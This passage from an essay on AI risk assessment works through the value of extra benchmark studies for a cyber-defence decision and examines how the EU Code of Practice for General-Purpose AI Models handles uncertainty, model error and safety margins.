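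A smaller variance is only worth paying for if it could change a decision. With equal weights, the company would buy the $6 million defence. Only a result of zero successes would change its mind, by lowering the weight on halving to 6%. This would happen 44.5% of the time if the five-step form is right, saving the company the $2.1 million that the defence would have wasted. It would happen 2.8% of the time if halving is right, and the company would then miss out on $9 million. The value of the study is therefore

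0.5 × (0.445 × 2.1 − 0.028 × 9) ≈ $0.34 million

A study that always identified the right form would be worth about $1.06 million. More benchmark runs would be worth nothing for this decision, because the defence would pay for itself on average even if the true score were 55%. If the defence cost only $3 million, none of these studies would be worth anything to the company, since it would buy the defence whatever the results.

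The ten attempts are also worth more when more people can use the results. For 100 companies facing the same choice, they would be worth about $34 million in total, although no single company would pay more than $340,000 for them. Governments or industry bodies therefore have a reason to fund such work. The calculation assumes that one of the two forms is right. Seven or more successes would be very unlikely under either form, and would be a good reason to look for a third form.

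Research money is sometimes better spent on measurement than on the model. Most of the uncertainty in METR's time horizons came from the choice of tasks, so adding more tasks was the better use of money there.

### What the EU's Code of Practice asks for

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives developers who want to sell the most capable models in the EU some guidance on reporting uncertainty. They can voluntarily follow it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake chaired the working groups behind its safety and security chapter, which covers what the Act calls systemic risks, such as large cyberattacks or loss of control over a model.

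Companies that sign the Code agree to use "at least state-of-the-art risk modelling methods" and to "estimate the probability and severity of harm". The estimates "may be quantitative, semi-quantitative, and/or qualitative", and the Code's examples include a score such as "moderate". A signatory can therefore comply without giving a number or an interval.

The Code requires companies to forecast when their models will reach the next risk tier, and to justify the forecast, "including underlying assumptions and uncertainties". Their report on each model must include "explanations of uncertainties and assumptions about how the model would be used". It must also describe the conditions under which the case for acceptable risk would no longer hold. These conditions could reveal a lot about model form if companies name the causal assumptions their case depends on.

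Companies must also add a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The margin must "be appropriate for the systemic risk" and "take into account potential limitations, changes, and uncertainties" of the sources of the risk, the assessments, and the effectiveness of mitigations. For assessments, the examples are "under-elicitation of model evaluations", which means failing to bring out a model's full ability, and "historical accuracy of similar assessments". Using historical accuracy to set the margin would be similar to Shlyakhter's correction.

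The Code does not distinguish measurement error from model error in a risk estimate. It comes closest in its evaluation standards, which separate internal validity from external validity. Internal validity is shown, for example, by "large enough sample sizes", while external validity allows results to serve "as a proxy for model behaviour outside the evaluation environment". These standards cover the step from the test to the model's behaviour elsewhere, but not the steps from that behaviour to harm. The phrase "measurement errors" appears in a narrower rule about when a company may treat a new model as no riskier than an older one. The Code doesn't call for a second risk model or for results under different assumptions. Guidance in other fields is more explicit. For example, the National Academies' *Environmental Decisions in the Face of Uncertainty* (2013) distinguishes model uncertainty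 from parameter uncertainty and says that handling them takes a mix of statistical analysis and expert judgement.

The Code's risk tiers make model error easier to overlook. Companies must define the tiers by what a model can do, and may add estimates of risk. When a company compares a test score with a capability tier, the only visible uncertainty is in the score. The company already made the uncertain inference from capability to harm when it defined the tier.

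The size of the safety margin can depend on which uncertainties a company includes. Suppose a company considers a real-world hacking success rate above 25% unacceptable. If it uses the five-step form and adds two standard errors for noise, it gets about 11%, and the system passes. If it gives both forms equal weight, the estimate is 19%, and adding one standard deviation for both uncertainties combined brings it to 30%, so the system fails. In a template for companies that sign the Code, METR (2025) has them apply safety margins "based on uncertainty levels", which would fit either calculation. Touzet and colleagues propose a stricter arrangement where independent experts audit a developer's risk model and a regulator compares the results with limits set in advance. An auditor could then ask why the company left out the halving form.
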